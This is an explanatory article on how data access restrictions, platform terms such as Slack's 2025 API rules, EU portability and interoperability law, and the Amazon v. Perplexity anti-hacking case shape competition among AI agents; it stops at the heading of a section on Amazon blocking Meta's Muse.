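# How data access restrictions and portability laws shape competition among AI agents

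## How AI agents reach data, and how firms can refuse them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks for a person or a company, such as searching files, sorting email or buying goods. It can open documents, fill in forms and send payments on other systems, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent therefore needs access to the user's messages, files, accounts and apps. Other firms hold most of these, and several of them (Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among them) sell their own agents. Their decisions about access therefore affect how well a rival's agent can work. Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it owns both an input and a product that needs that input. Foreclosure occurs when such a firm shuts rivals out by denying or degrading the input.

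Regulators in a number of countries have made telephone companies let departing customers keep their numbers, and made banks share account records they once kept to themselves. Lawmakers and courts are now working out which similar rules should apply to AI agents. In the European Union, some already apply through the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for a small group of very large platforms, called gatekeepers.

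### What one task requires

If the owner of a small company tells an agent, "Find the contract we agreed last month and pay the invoice," the agent needs access to at least four separate systems.

| Step | Data the agent needs | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which contract the owner means | Last month's email, chat messages and calendar entries | Read messages and calendar |
| Find the final version | Shared drive or e-signature service, with version history | Search and read files |
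| Find the invoice and check it against the contract | Accounts inbox, accounting software, past payments | Read financial records |
| Pay | Company bank account, supplier's bank details | Make a payment, usually up to a limit and with the owner's approval |
| Record the payment | Accounting software | Change financial records |

An agent may continue a task even when it lacks access to some of the relevant data. If the owner agreed to a lower price in a chat message that the agent cannot read, the agent may match the invoice to an earlier draft of the contract and pay too much. Nothing in the data it can read would reveal that the message was missing. An agent with partial access can therefore look worse than a rival that runs on the same model with full access.

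In *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, gave a similar list of what office agents need: messaging services, calendars, documents and specialist business software. It added that such agents often run continuously or on a schedule, so they need access that lasts after the user has stopped working.

### Five routes to the data

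The official route is an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The owner approves the connection once, and the service issues an access token, a digital key with set limits that the owner or the service can cancel. The agent can then request every message from one supplier in a given month and receive a structured list, often in less than a second. An API is usually the fastest and most dependable way to fetch a known item, but the provider chooses which data and functions to include. An accounting API might let a program read invoices but not mark them as paid.

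Each service designs its API differently, so connecting ten agents to twenty services would take two hundred integrations. A connector is a ready-made link that spares the agent's developer this work. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created and then gave to a foundation within the Linux Foundation at the end of 2025. A service sets up one MCP server, and any agent with a matching client can connect to it, so about thirty pieces of software (ten clients and twenty servers) replace the two hundred integrations. The server offers tools (functions that fetch data or perform an action), resources (files the agent can read) and prompts (written instructions for a task). The Autorité gave the example of the French government's open-data site, whose server has one tool to search for datasets and another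 to describe them. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active MCP servers by the end of 2025.

MCP mainly saves set-up time. A connector built on an API can reach no more data than the API does, and the agent can perform only the actions the server lists. One firm that answered the French authority's consultation complained that the standard changes often, that connections to remote servers can be unstable, and that nobody has solved how to pass a user's permissions safely through several layers of software.

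A third route is to copy the data first. The company, or a search supplier working for it, exports its messages and files into one store, builds an index and lets the agent search that. This is the best route for a vague request such as "the contract we agreed last month", because a single query covers years of email, chat and documents. However, the copy goes out of date between updates, and it must preserve each employee's access rights, or the agent will show people files they should not see. The agent can use the index to find an invoice but not to pay it. This route also depends on software suppliers allowing bulk copying, which Slack, the workplace messaging service, restricted in its 2025 terms.

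An agent can also work without the supplier's help by using a web browser in which the customer has already logged in. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2025) describes early products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that capture what is on the screen, then click and type as a person would. This requires no API or special permission from the website. The older practice of screen scraping also uses the pages a human user would see, with a program that logs in and collects data from them. Using a browser is slow because each page has to load and the model has to interpret it, so it is poorly suited to reading 50,000 messages. But the agent can in principle do everything the customer can do on the site, including making payments, unless a security check requires the customer to respond personally.

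The last route is through the phone's or computer's operating system. An agent with this access can read notifications, open local files, respond to a spoken wake word and move between apps, so it could copy a figure from a message into a banking app without a connector to either. On a desktop computer, users can often grant much of this access themselves. Claude Cowork, for example, works directly on a user's local files. Phones are more closed, and the company that controls the operating system decides what an outside agent may access. Some firms told the Autorité that integrated agents get privileges such as wake words and wider access to sensors and notifications. Perplexity, an AI search company, obtained its own voice command on Samsung phones, but by agreement with Samsung. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must open to others on Android.

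### How firms refuse

A firm can refuse a rival's agent in several ways, and which ones work depends on how the agent reaches the data. Contract terms are the easiest to use. The firm keeps its API technically open but forbids certain uses, such as storing the data, and can cancel the token of any developer that ignores the terms.

A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. A limit of one request a minute, with 100 messages in each reply, barely slows an agent that wants a single conversation. But a company that wants to index two million messages would have to wait 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks, while the supplier's own agent reads the same messages from inside without waiting. Fees can have a similar effect. A charge for each request is small for one lookup but adds up for an agent that checks the inbox every few minutes, and a vertically integrated supplier pays the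 charge to itself.

Technical blocks range from leaving a function out of the API to detecting and shutting out automated browsers. Respondents to the French consultation mentioned degraded API functions, and one described friction that platforms add deliberately to discourage people from using other assistants. Lawsuits matter most against agents that use a browser, because the website has no access token to cancel. Amazon blocked agents from several companies and then sued Perplexity, whose browser made purchases through customers' accounts.

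Firms have defensible reasons for many of these limits. A badly written agent can overload a server, and a stolen token can expose an entire mailbox. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a rate limit alone whether it protects users or shuts out rivals. The regulator can learn more by comparing the access a firm gives outsiders with the access it gives its own agent.

### Portability, interoperability and access mandates

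Laws that open data differ in what they would let the owner's agent do. Data portability is a user's ability to take data from one provider to another. One-off portability means a single export, such as a downloaded mailbox, which would include last month's contract but not tomorrow's invoice. With continuous portability, the provider keeps sending new data for as long as the user wants, so the agent would receive the invoice when it arrives. The agent still could not pay the invoice, because portability transfers data without giving access to the provider's functions.

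Interoperability means that two services work together while the user keeps both. The owner keeps the same email and accounting suppliers, and an outside agent reads and writes data in them. An access mandate is a legal duty to let authorised third parties use data or functions. It can require a continuous supply of data, interoperability or both. The best-known mandates make banks open customer accounts to approved apps, and some cover payments as well as balances.

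These tools affect switching costs, meaning what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier. Portability lowers these costs, while interoperability lets the customer try a rival's agent and keep the same mail or accounting service. Agents also create switching costs. As the Autorité observed, a company that has spent months granting an agent access, correcting its mistakes and explaining its preferences would have to repeat that work with another agent.

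The DMA contains several of these duties. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers that control an operating system to give outside services the same interoperability with its hardware and software features as their own services get. Articles 6(9) and 6(10) require gatekeepers to give users and businesses, respectively, continuous, real-time access to data. Bostoen and Krämer concluded that the DMA is "surprisingly ready for agentic AI", because agents are most likely to be refused access at the operating system, and the Commission has already designated iOS, Android and Windows. Their project had support from Meta, Qualcomm and regulators such as Britain's Ofcom, though the views are their own.

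Their argument is persuasive for consumers' phones but less so for the company owner, whose contract and invoice sit in e-signature and accounting software, usually from suppliers that are not gatekeepers. The phone maker would have a duty to the agent, but the accounting supplier would not. AI services were also not on the list of designated services when the Autorité published its opinion, so users could not invoke the DMA to move an assistant's data elsewhere. Another EU law, the Data Act, has made it easier for customers to change cloud provider since September 2025, but it does not specifically target agents.

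### The French authority's opinion on the market

The Autorité's July 2026 opinion is a broad official study of competition between agents. The authority began the study on its own initiative in January 2026, ran a public consultation from 29 January to 6 March, received about forty contributions and held hearings. It also exchanged views with other authorities, including those of Italy, Britain and the United States. In May it asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions to see which websites their answers drew on. It described this test as illustrative and not statistically significant.

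An opinion of this type describes a sector and makes recommendations, but does not decide whether any firm has broken the law. Much of the evidence on refusals of access consists of statements from unnamed respondents, some of whom probably compete with the platforms they criticise.

According to the opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. The figure is a share of users and comes from Sensor Tower, a market data company. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures "True Audience", the number of unique users across mobile apps and the web. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives the shares as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, which add up to 84.4%. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports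 the monthly users behind those shares as more than 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million, respectively.

Each of these pairs implies a total of roughly 2.4 billion users. That total appears to be the sum of every service's audience, which would count someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. The measure also leaves out revenue and how much work people hand over. The Autorité counted assistants that only converse as agents, so 84% is a share of people who use AI assistants and gives little evidence of who leads in tasks such as paying invoices. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, the Chinese service DeepSeek and Gemini had nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude outside the top three. The market is concentrated by either measure, though the leading services differ.

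The Autorité found that entering the market is easier than expanding in it. Instead of training a model, a newcomer can now rent one through an API or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200, and even Amazon and Apple use other firms' models in their products. Renting makes a newcomer dependent on the supplier, which controls price, quality and updates. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its two strongest models for several weeks.

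Growth is harder because a new agent has to reach users whom the large platforms already have. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has about three billion users. The built-in agent usually gets deeper and simpler access to the documents around it than an outsider gets through the published interfaces. Running costs also grow with use. Agent tasks can consume up to 1,000 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers bill) as an ordinary task, according to research cited in the opinion.

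OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the top three without owning an operating system, an office suite or a large messaging service. The Autorité attributed OpenAI's position largely to being first. Anthropic grew through other companies' channels, selling its models on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and connecting Claude to Slack and Microsoft 365. So a firm can grow without owning the data or the distribution, but Anthropic relied on companies that sell competing agents and could change their terms.

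*AI agents* (2026), the Autorité de la concurrence's press release on its opinion, describes the data quality barrier as "less significant for specialised AI agents". The Autorité is more cautious in the full opinion, where it considers the barrier highest for general-purpose and news agents and suggests that, in professional uses, access to the client's internal data could perhaps replace the large proprietary datasets that incumbents hold. Elsewhere it noted that developers who adapt a model to law or medicine often struggle to obtain confidential data from those fields. Specialised agents therefore still have a data access problem, but it concerns different data. An accounting agent may not need a search index of the whole web, but it does need the client's ledger, and the client's software supplier may control access to it.

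The Autorité's six recommendations rely mainly on existing law. It wants authorities to apply current rules fully, prefer guidelines to new legislation, and make any new rules at EU level. It asks competition authorities to watch large firms' investments in rival agent developers and to check that users can really choose an agent other than the default one. It also wants fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute models, better information for users, and open shopping-agent standards that no dominant firm controls.

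The fifth recommendation is the most relevant to the owner's invoice. It urges firms to adopt technical and contractual terms that let outside agents work with their services, and to let users change agents without significant loss of information or functions. This is a request with no deadline or penalty, and the firms may profit from refusing it. To show that existing law can be enforced quickly, the Autorité cited the interim orders that made Meta keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants. Such orders require a case that the firm is dominant in its market, so an accounting supplier with a tenth of its market could refuse the owner's agent with little risk of facing one.

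## Business software suppliers that changed their terms

Contracts govern most access to business software, and the supplier can often change the contract unilaterally. Slack is the best-documented case. Its owner, Salesforce, sells software for tracking customers and sales, as well as its own AI agents, called Agentforce. On 29 May 2025, Salesforce published new rules for outside software that reads Slack messages. Customers that had not negotiated special terms accepted the rules by continuing to use Slack, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025).

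### The terms of May 2025

Slack's older terms, in effect since September 2022, already barred developers from using the API to compete with Slack (Slack, 2022). They also let Slack end a developer's access without notice or reason. But they did not prohibit storage or bulk export, so a search company could copy a customer's messages, index them and keep the copy up to date.

Slack's new terms ended that practice by prohibiting outside developers from exporting messages and files in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes, and training large language models on the data. National Law Review described the last ban as covering any use in language models, but under the current contract an app may still pass Slack messages to a model as context for answering a question.

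A developer that sells to many companies must also list its app in Slack's app store, the Slack Marketplace, or sign a separate agreement with Slack or Salesforce. Listing is free, but Slack reviews the app's security and the permissions it requests. The rule covers free apps that connect to a paid product. It also covers templates, so a search company cannot avoid the rule by giving each customer instructions for building its own app.

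Slack reinforced the rule with a rate limit. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a newly installed commercial app from outside the Marketplace can request channel history once a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time. An app that a customer builds for its own use can fetch 1,000 messages per request and make at least 50 requests a minute. The customer's app could in principle read two million messages in 40 minutes, while the unlisted commercial app would need about 93 days. The unlisted app can read at most 21,600 messages a day, so it would fall further behind every day at a company whose staff send 30,000.

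Smaller AI companies had to rebuild their products. Dust, whose customers create agents that draw on company data, stopped importing Slack messages for new customers in July 2025, as a suspension. It split its product into a chat bot and a separate data connection to meet the new requirements, and worked with Slack on a Marketplace listing.

In place of bulk copying, Slack offered the Real-time Search API, at first to a few partners. An app sends a query on behalf of one user, and Slack returns matching messages and files that the user has permission to see. The app can then request the rest of a thread or the messages around a result. In *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025), which announced the API, Slack also promised an MCP server that it was developing with Anthropic.

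### What Glean lost

Glean sells a search tool that covers many of a company's applications. Before Slack changed its terms, Glean's customers could add their Slack messages to its index and to its knowledge graph, a map of the links between people, documents and projects. Glean could then compare a Slack message with an email or a contract using a single ranking method because it had already processed them all. With query-by-query access, Glean must request likely matches from Slack for each search and can rank only what Slack returns.

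Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* says that Slack finds those matches by keyword search by default, which can match "plan" with "planning" but will not find a message about "profit" when the query is "revenue". Keyword search also leaves out presentations, images and other non-text files. Semantic search, which matches by meaning, works only if the query looks like a question and the customer has a Business+ or Enterprise+ plan. The quality of Glean's answers therefore depends partly on the customer's Slack plan, and the plans that improve them include Slack's own AI search.

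If the company owner from the earlier example agreed to a lower price by writing "OK, nine thousand then, go ahead", a keyword search for "contract price" would miss the message. An index might find it if it had linked the conversation to the draft contract because the same two people shared the draft that morning. Stored data also helps with questions about many messages, such as how often a supplier delivered late last year. Answering that accurately means reading every relevant conversation, but a search returns only the best matches.

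Query-by-query access avoids the out-of-date results and permission errors that a stored copy can produce. For someone looking for one known message, live search may work as well as an index or better. Glean objected to the effect on broader uses. In an email, it warned customers that the change was making it harder for them to use their own Slack messages with the AI product they had picked, as The Information reported in a story that Reuters relayed in the Cyprus Mail.

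### Salesforce's reasons

Slack justified the changes as data protection. It argued that AI makes large stores of conversation more valuable and more dangerous, and that unreviewed apps could use the two history functions to extract sensitive messages in bulk. Copying messages out of Slack also weakens its access controls, because an outside index might still show a private channel's messages to an employee who has left the channel.

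These reasons support the rate limit better than they support the storage ban. Slack applies the low limit to apps it has not reviewed, and any developer can apply for a free review. But Marketplace apps that have passed the review still cannot export messages in bulk. Slack does let approved security and compliance products, such as legal archives, make bulk copies through a separate Discovery API. It evidently considers the risk of copying manageable for some products, and it could have offered search companies similar access on the condition that they recheck permissions at every query and delete what the customer deletes.

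National Law Review reported that many in the industry suspected Salesforce wanted the conversations for its own AI products. The article named no one who held this view and offered no internal evidence. Salesforce does have different rights from outsiders, since its customer terms let it train models on Slack data for services the customer uses. However, Slack's *Privacy Principles* rule out training generative models on that data unless the customer opts in, and Slack's own AI features run on other companies' language models. Salesforce's main advantage over Glean is therefore probably in retrieval, because the API terms bind outside developers but still let Salesforce's own search use a full index.

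### Access in late 2026

Slack has since relaxed parts of the rules. It had planned to extend the low rate limit to existing installations of unlisted apps in September 2025, and then in March 2026, but its current notice exempts them. In October 2025 Slack revised the terms to allow temporary caching and to clarify that the restrictions apply only to apps that a developer distributes outside its own organisation. National Law Review had warned that companies would have to redesign in-house models built on Slack archives, but Slack maintained that this part of the terms had never applied to internal apps.

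The terms that Slack (2025) put into force on 10 October, together with its developer notices, give the following position.

| Type of app | Reading channel history | Real-time search | Bulk export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own internal app | 1,000 messages per request, 50 or more requests a minute | Yes | No ban |
| Marketplace app | Earlier, higher limits | Yes | Banned, except for approved security and compliance uses |
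| Unlisted commercial app, existing installation | Earlier, higher limits | No | Banned |
| Unlisted commercial app, new installation | 15 messages a minute | No | Banned |

A large company with its own engineers can therefore still build a full index of its messages and connect it to a model it runs itself, but a small company that would rather buy such a product cannot, because the supplier would be a third party.

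Salesforce has also brought outside agents into its products by agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI teammate that works inside Slack. Some Salesforce employees worried that it competed with Agentforce and with Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*). In August, Slack launched Slack Code, which puts coding agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel into shared channels. It works on every Slack plan, but customers need their own access to each agent (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*). Later that month, Salesforce announced Claudeforce, a partnership that lets Claude read and update sales records through a plugin with 37 ready-made skills (Salesforce, 2026).

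Salesforce probably would not have made these deals if it wanted to exclude every rival. But it still controls which agents get the deepest access, and Anthropic, with one of the most popular assistants, has more to offer in a negotiation than Dust does.

Salesforce is starting to charge for access as well. In October 2026 The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, possibly from November, as a step towards usage fees. In December LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported that Salesforce's pricing now distinguishes agents for business teams from more autonomous "enterprise" agents, which consume paid credits when they use its MCP server. Google will also require outside agents to register to use Gmail and its other Workspace applications from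 early 2027, and will start charging later that year, according to Battelle (2026), in *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?*.

### When closing pays

Competition authorities that suspect foreclosure usually ask whether the firm could shut rivals out, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer. In an invented example of the profit question, a platform has 1,000 business customers, each paying $100 a month, and earns another $20 a month from each one that buys its own AI assistant. 40% of customers buy that assistant if the platform lets rival assistants in, and 70% do if it shuts them out. For simplicity, all revenue counts as profit.

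| Policy | Customers who stay | Platform | Assistant | Access fees | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 1,000 | $100,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $108,000 |
| Closed, nobody leaves | 1,000 | $100,000 | $14,000 | $0 | $114,000 |
| Closed, 53 customers leave | 947 | $94,700 | $13,258 | $0 | $107,958 |
| Open with a $10 fee | 1,000 | $100,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $114,000 |

Closing the API gains the platform $6 for each original customer, which is 30% of the $20 the assistant earns. Each customer who leaves costs it $114, the $100 subscription plus an average of $14 from the assistant. Closing is therefore profitable if fewer than 6/114 of customers leave, or about 5.3%. If the assistant earned $50 instead of $20, the threshold would rise to 15/135, or about 11%. As AI products bring in a larger share of a software company's income, the company can lose more customers over a closed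 API and still profit from closing it.

Suppose the platform charges $10 a month for each customer that uses a rival's assistant. If all of the other 600 customers use one and the fee drives nobody away, it earns as much as closing access would if no customers left. The platform should then prefer the fee if it expects to lose even one customer by closing access. If only 300 customers used a rival's assistant, the fee would bring in $3,000 a month, and closing access would earn more unless over 2.6% of customers left.

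The fee can still harm rivals. If the platform's assistant costs the customer $20 a month and a rival's is equally good, the rival can charge only $10, because the customer also pays the platform a $10 fee. A rival that spends $12 a month per customer on computing would lose money, even if the platform's own assistant cost just as much to run. The example would predict Salesforce's move towards registration and credits if the company feared losing customers. A supplier might also make that move because its servers were handling much more automated traffic. Comparing the fee with the cost of that traffic would help a regulator distinguish the two explanations.

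Slack may have reason to restrict copies of a company's messages even if it earns nothing from its own assistant, because an agent with a full copy would make it easier for the company to move to another chat service. Chicago school economists have long doubted that a platform gains by excluding a good complementary product. If Glean makes Slack more useful, for example, Slack can charge more. This argument is weaker when the outside product could eventually replace the platform.

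Customers are also less likely to leave if a platform's terms prevent them from taking their history along, so the platform takes less risk by restricting access. Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) compared Slack to an imaginary camera app whose customers must buy a more expensive plan before they can ask for their own photos, and may then be refused. Zulip has an interest in the comparison because it sells a competing chat service, but the point about switching costs holds for any supplier that makes export difficult.

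### Windsurf, Celonis and LinkedIn

Suppliers can also withdraw access to AI models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had sold to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, with less than a week's notice. Reports said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and the company also cited limited computing capacity. Anthropic sold its own coding agent, Claude Code. Windsurf kept operating by offering other models and letting customers connect with their own Anthropic accounts, but it lost a model that many programmers preferred. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access.

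Windsurf's experience shows how much a company that rents its model depends on the supplier, a risk the French competition authority also identified. But the argument for a duty to supply was weaker than in Slack's case, because Windsurf could turn to OpenAI's or Google's models, while no other supplier holds a company's Slack messages.

SAP's dispute with Celonis more closely resembles Glean's. SAP sells the software in which many large companies record orders, deliveries and payments. Celonis sells process mining, which uses those records to reconstruct how work moves through a company and where it gets stuck. This requires continuously copying a large volume of data. SAP once resold Celonis's product, but in 2021 it bought Signavio, a competing supplier. In March 2025 Celonis sued SAP in a federal court in California, alleging that SAP was using its control of the records to push customers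 towards Signavio, including by charging them excessive fees to send their own data to outside companies. SAP has contested the claims. If Celonis's description is accurate, the fees work like the $10 charge in the example, except that heavy extraction could make them much larger.

LinkedIn's restriction affects individuals more than companies. Battelle wrote that since the start of December 2026, members have been unable to download the email addresses, job titles and employers of their connections. The stated purpose is to prevent spam and the resale of personal details. Battelle, who argues for a "Data Bill of Rights", replied that the change also keeps members on the site and deprives their AI agents of a useful contact list. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistant. LinkedIn's privacy argument is stronger than Slack's in one respect, because an email address is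 the personal data of the contact, who never agreed to give it to someone else's agent.

LinkedIn is also a designated service under the DMA, unlike Slack or SAP's business software. Members in the EU therefore have a right to continuous access to data they provided or generated by using the service. LinkedIn could argue that this right doesn't cover a connection's job title, since the connection supplied it.

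### What the EU Data Act requires of business software

The Data Act also applies to suppliers that are not gatekeepers. One of its chapters, in force since 12 September 2025, governs switching between "data processing services". The Act's preamble confirms that this term includes software delivered over the internet as well as rented servers, so the chapter covers most cloud messaging and accounting services. It does not cover software that customers run on their own machines, as many SAP customers do, and it exempts services built mainly to one customer's specifications from some of the duties.

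A customer can end its contract with no more than two months' notice. The supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer must have at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. It can take data including what it put into the service and what its use of the service generated, but not the supplier's trade secrets. Where no common standard applies, the supplier must export the data in a common machine-readable format. The supplier can charge no more than its costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it cannot charge for switching.

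These rights would help a company leave Slack and take its messages to a competitor. They raise the likely number of departures in the closure example, which makes closure less attractive. They would not have helped Windsurf, because the Act lets customers leave a supplier but does not require the supplier to keep serving them.

Glean's customers wanted to keep Slack and use Glean beside it. Article 34 of the EU Data Act extends several of the switching duties, including the duty to provide open interfaces free of charge, to services that a customer uses in parallel. A European company could argue that Slack must therefore let it send its Slack messages to an outside search service. Slack could reply that the Real-time Search API is already an open interface, and that the Act does not entitle an outside company to keep a permanent copy of the messages while the customer still uses Slack.

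The Act treats fees for parallel use more leniently. After January 2027, a supplier may still charge for transferring data out, but only enough to cover its costs. That cap would apply to Salesforce's credits if they count as a charge for moving data, but not if they are the price of a separate service, which is how Salesforce has good reason to describe them.

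## Amazon, Perplexity and Meta: agents that use a customer's login

Slack could restrict Glean by changing the terms of its API, but a website has no such control over an agent that works in a customer's logged-in browser. Amazon has tried to stop two agents that use customers' logins, suing Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025 and blocking Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

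Comet runs on the user's own computer and works much like Google Chrome, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose the company owner from the earlier example has logged in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to reorder the printer paper the office bought in March. The appeals court later described how the Assistant works, in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Applied to the printer paper, the steps are:

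1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page and sends it from the owner's computer to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers analyse the image and send back an instruction, such as opening the order history.
3. Comet follows the instruction on the owner's computer and requests the next page from Amazon, as it would if the owner had clicked.
4. Amazon sends that page to the owner's computer, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

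The cycle repeats until the Assistant has ordered the paper. Amazon receives requests only from the owner's browser, not from Perplexity's servers, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). But the screenshots can show Perplexity anything on the page, including the owner's address and past orders.

The parties also disagreed about whether the Assistant should identify itself. Browsers send websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). With such a string, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still served people who were browsing with Comet themselves.

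### The lawsuit and the March injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon repeated this after the launch and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity called this bullying and did not stop.

Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what Amazon had to prove:

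- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- It had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
- It obtained information by doing so.
- The information came from a "protected computer", a term that covers any computer used in interstate commerce.
- The conduct caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon had refused permission and that customers' consent could not replace Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts. It kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western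 states, held that this violated the CFAA.

Judge Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), required it to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Perplexity appealed, and two appeals judges suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

Courts must also consider whether a preliminary injunction serves the public interest. Judge Chesney said the public has an interest in preventing unauthorised access to computers. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog, objected that this reasoning makes the CFAA "one giant circle of enforcing platform preferences", since the platform decides what counts as unauthorised. It accepted that platforms have real interests to protect.

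Several organisations argued that the case affected more than shopping. Perplexity's supporters in the appeal included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, the ACLU warned that a win for Amazon could threaten ad blockers, page translators and screen readers for people with low vision. Like Perplexity's agent, these tools act for the user on pages whose owners might prefer to forbid them. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs.

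### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depended on the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court had defined in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation. The panel reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so it was the user who entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel held that neither was by itself an entry into Amazon's servers.

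Whether the Assistant is a tool or a person cannot settle the question alone. The federal definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies, and a hacker is responsible for a break-in carried out by a program. Amazon therefore needed to show only that Perplexity entered through the Assistant, even if the Assistant is not a person. The panel's stronger reason was that every request to Amazon came from the user's computer. It used the same fact to distinguish the case from *Power Ventures* and to compare Comet with a browser extension made by BrandTotal.

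| Software | What it did | Computer that contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | The company's own | Company liable (2016) |
| BrandTotal's extension | Passively collected data Meta had already sent to the user | The user's | Court declined to find liability (2022) |
| Comet's Assistant | Navigated Amazon and bought goods at the user's request | The user's | Liability unlikely (2026) |

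The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension. It also noted that the judges in *Power Ventures* had focused on authorisation and simply assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. The panel could therefore rule for Perplexity without overturning the earlier decision.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If shopping through the Assistant were hacking, the customers who used it might also be criminals, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this.

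The reasoning is weaker for the California statute, which also covers "causing" a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers determine each step the Assistant takes, so Amazon could plausibly argue that Perplexity causes the access. The panel answered that the user causes it, because the user decides to shop on Amazon and directs the Assistant.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The judges considered this harm abstract, partly because customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. They also found little evidence of a cybersecurity risk. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

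### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Amazon could succeed with contract or tort claims (a tort is a civil wrong, such as interfering with someone's property). The result might also be different for an agent that acts with more autonomy, one whose developer controls it more closely, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The panel judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, so a trial could still end differently.

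The exception for direct contact matters most to developers. Comet's design requires the owner's computer to stay on while the Assistant works, so an office agent that has to run around the clock is easier to host on the developer's own servers. The agents best suited to long tasks therefore have the least protection under the ruling.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's decision should not "occupy the field" where so little case law exists, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected the request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

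On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The allegation could revive the hacking claim if the evidence shows that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly.

### Amazon blocks Muse

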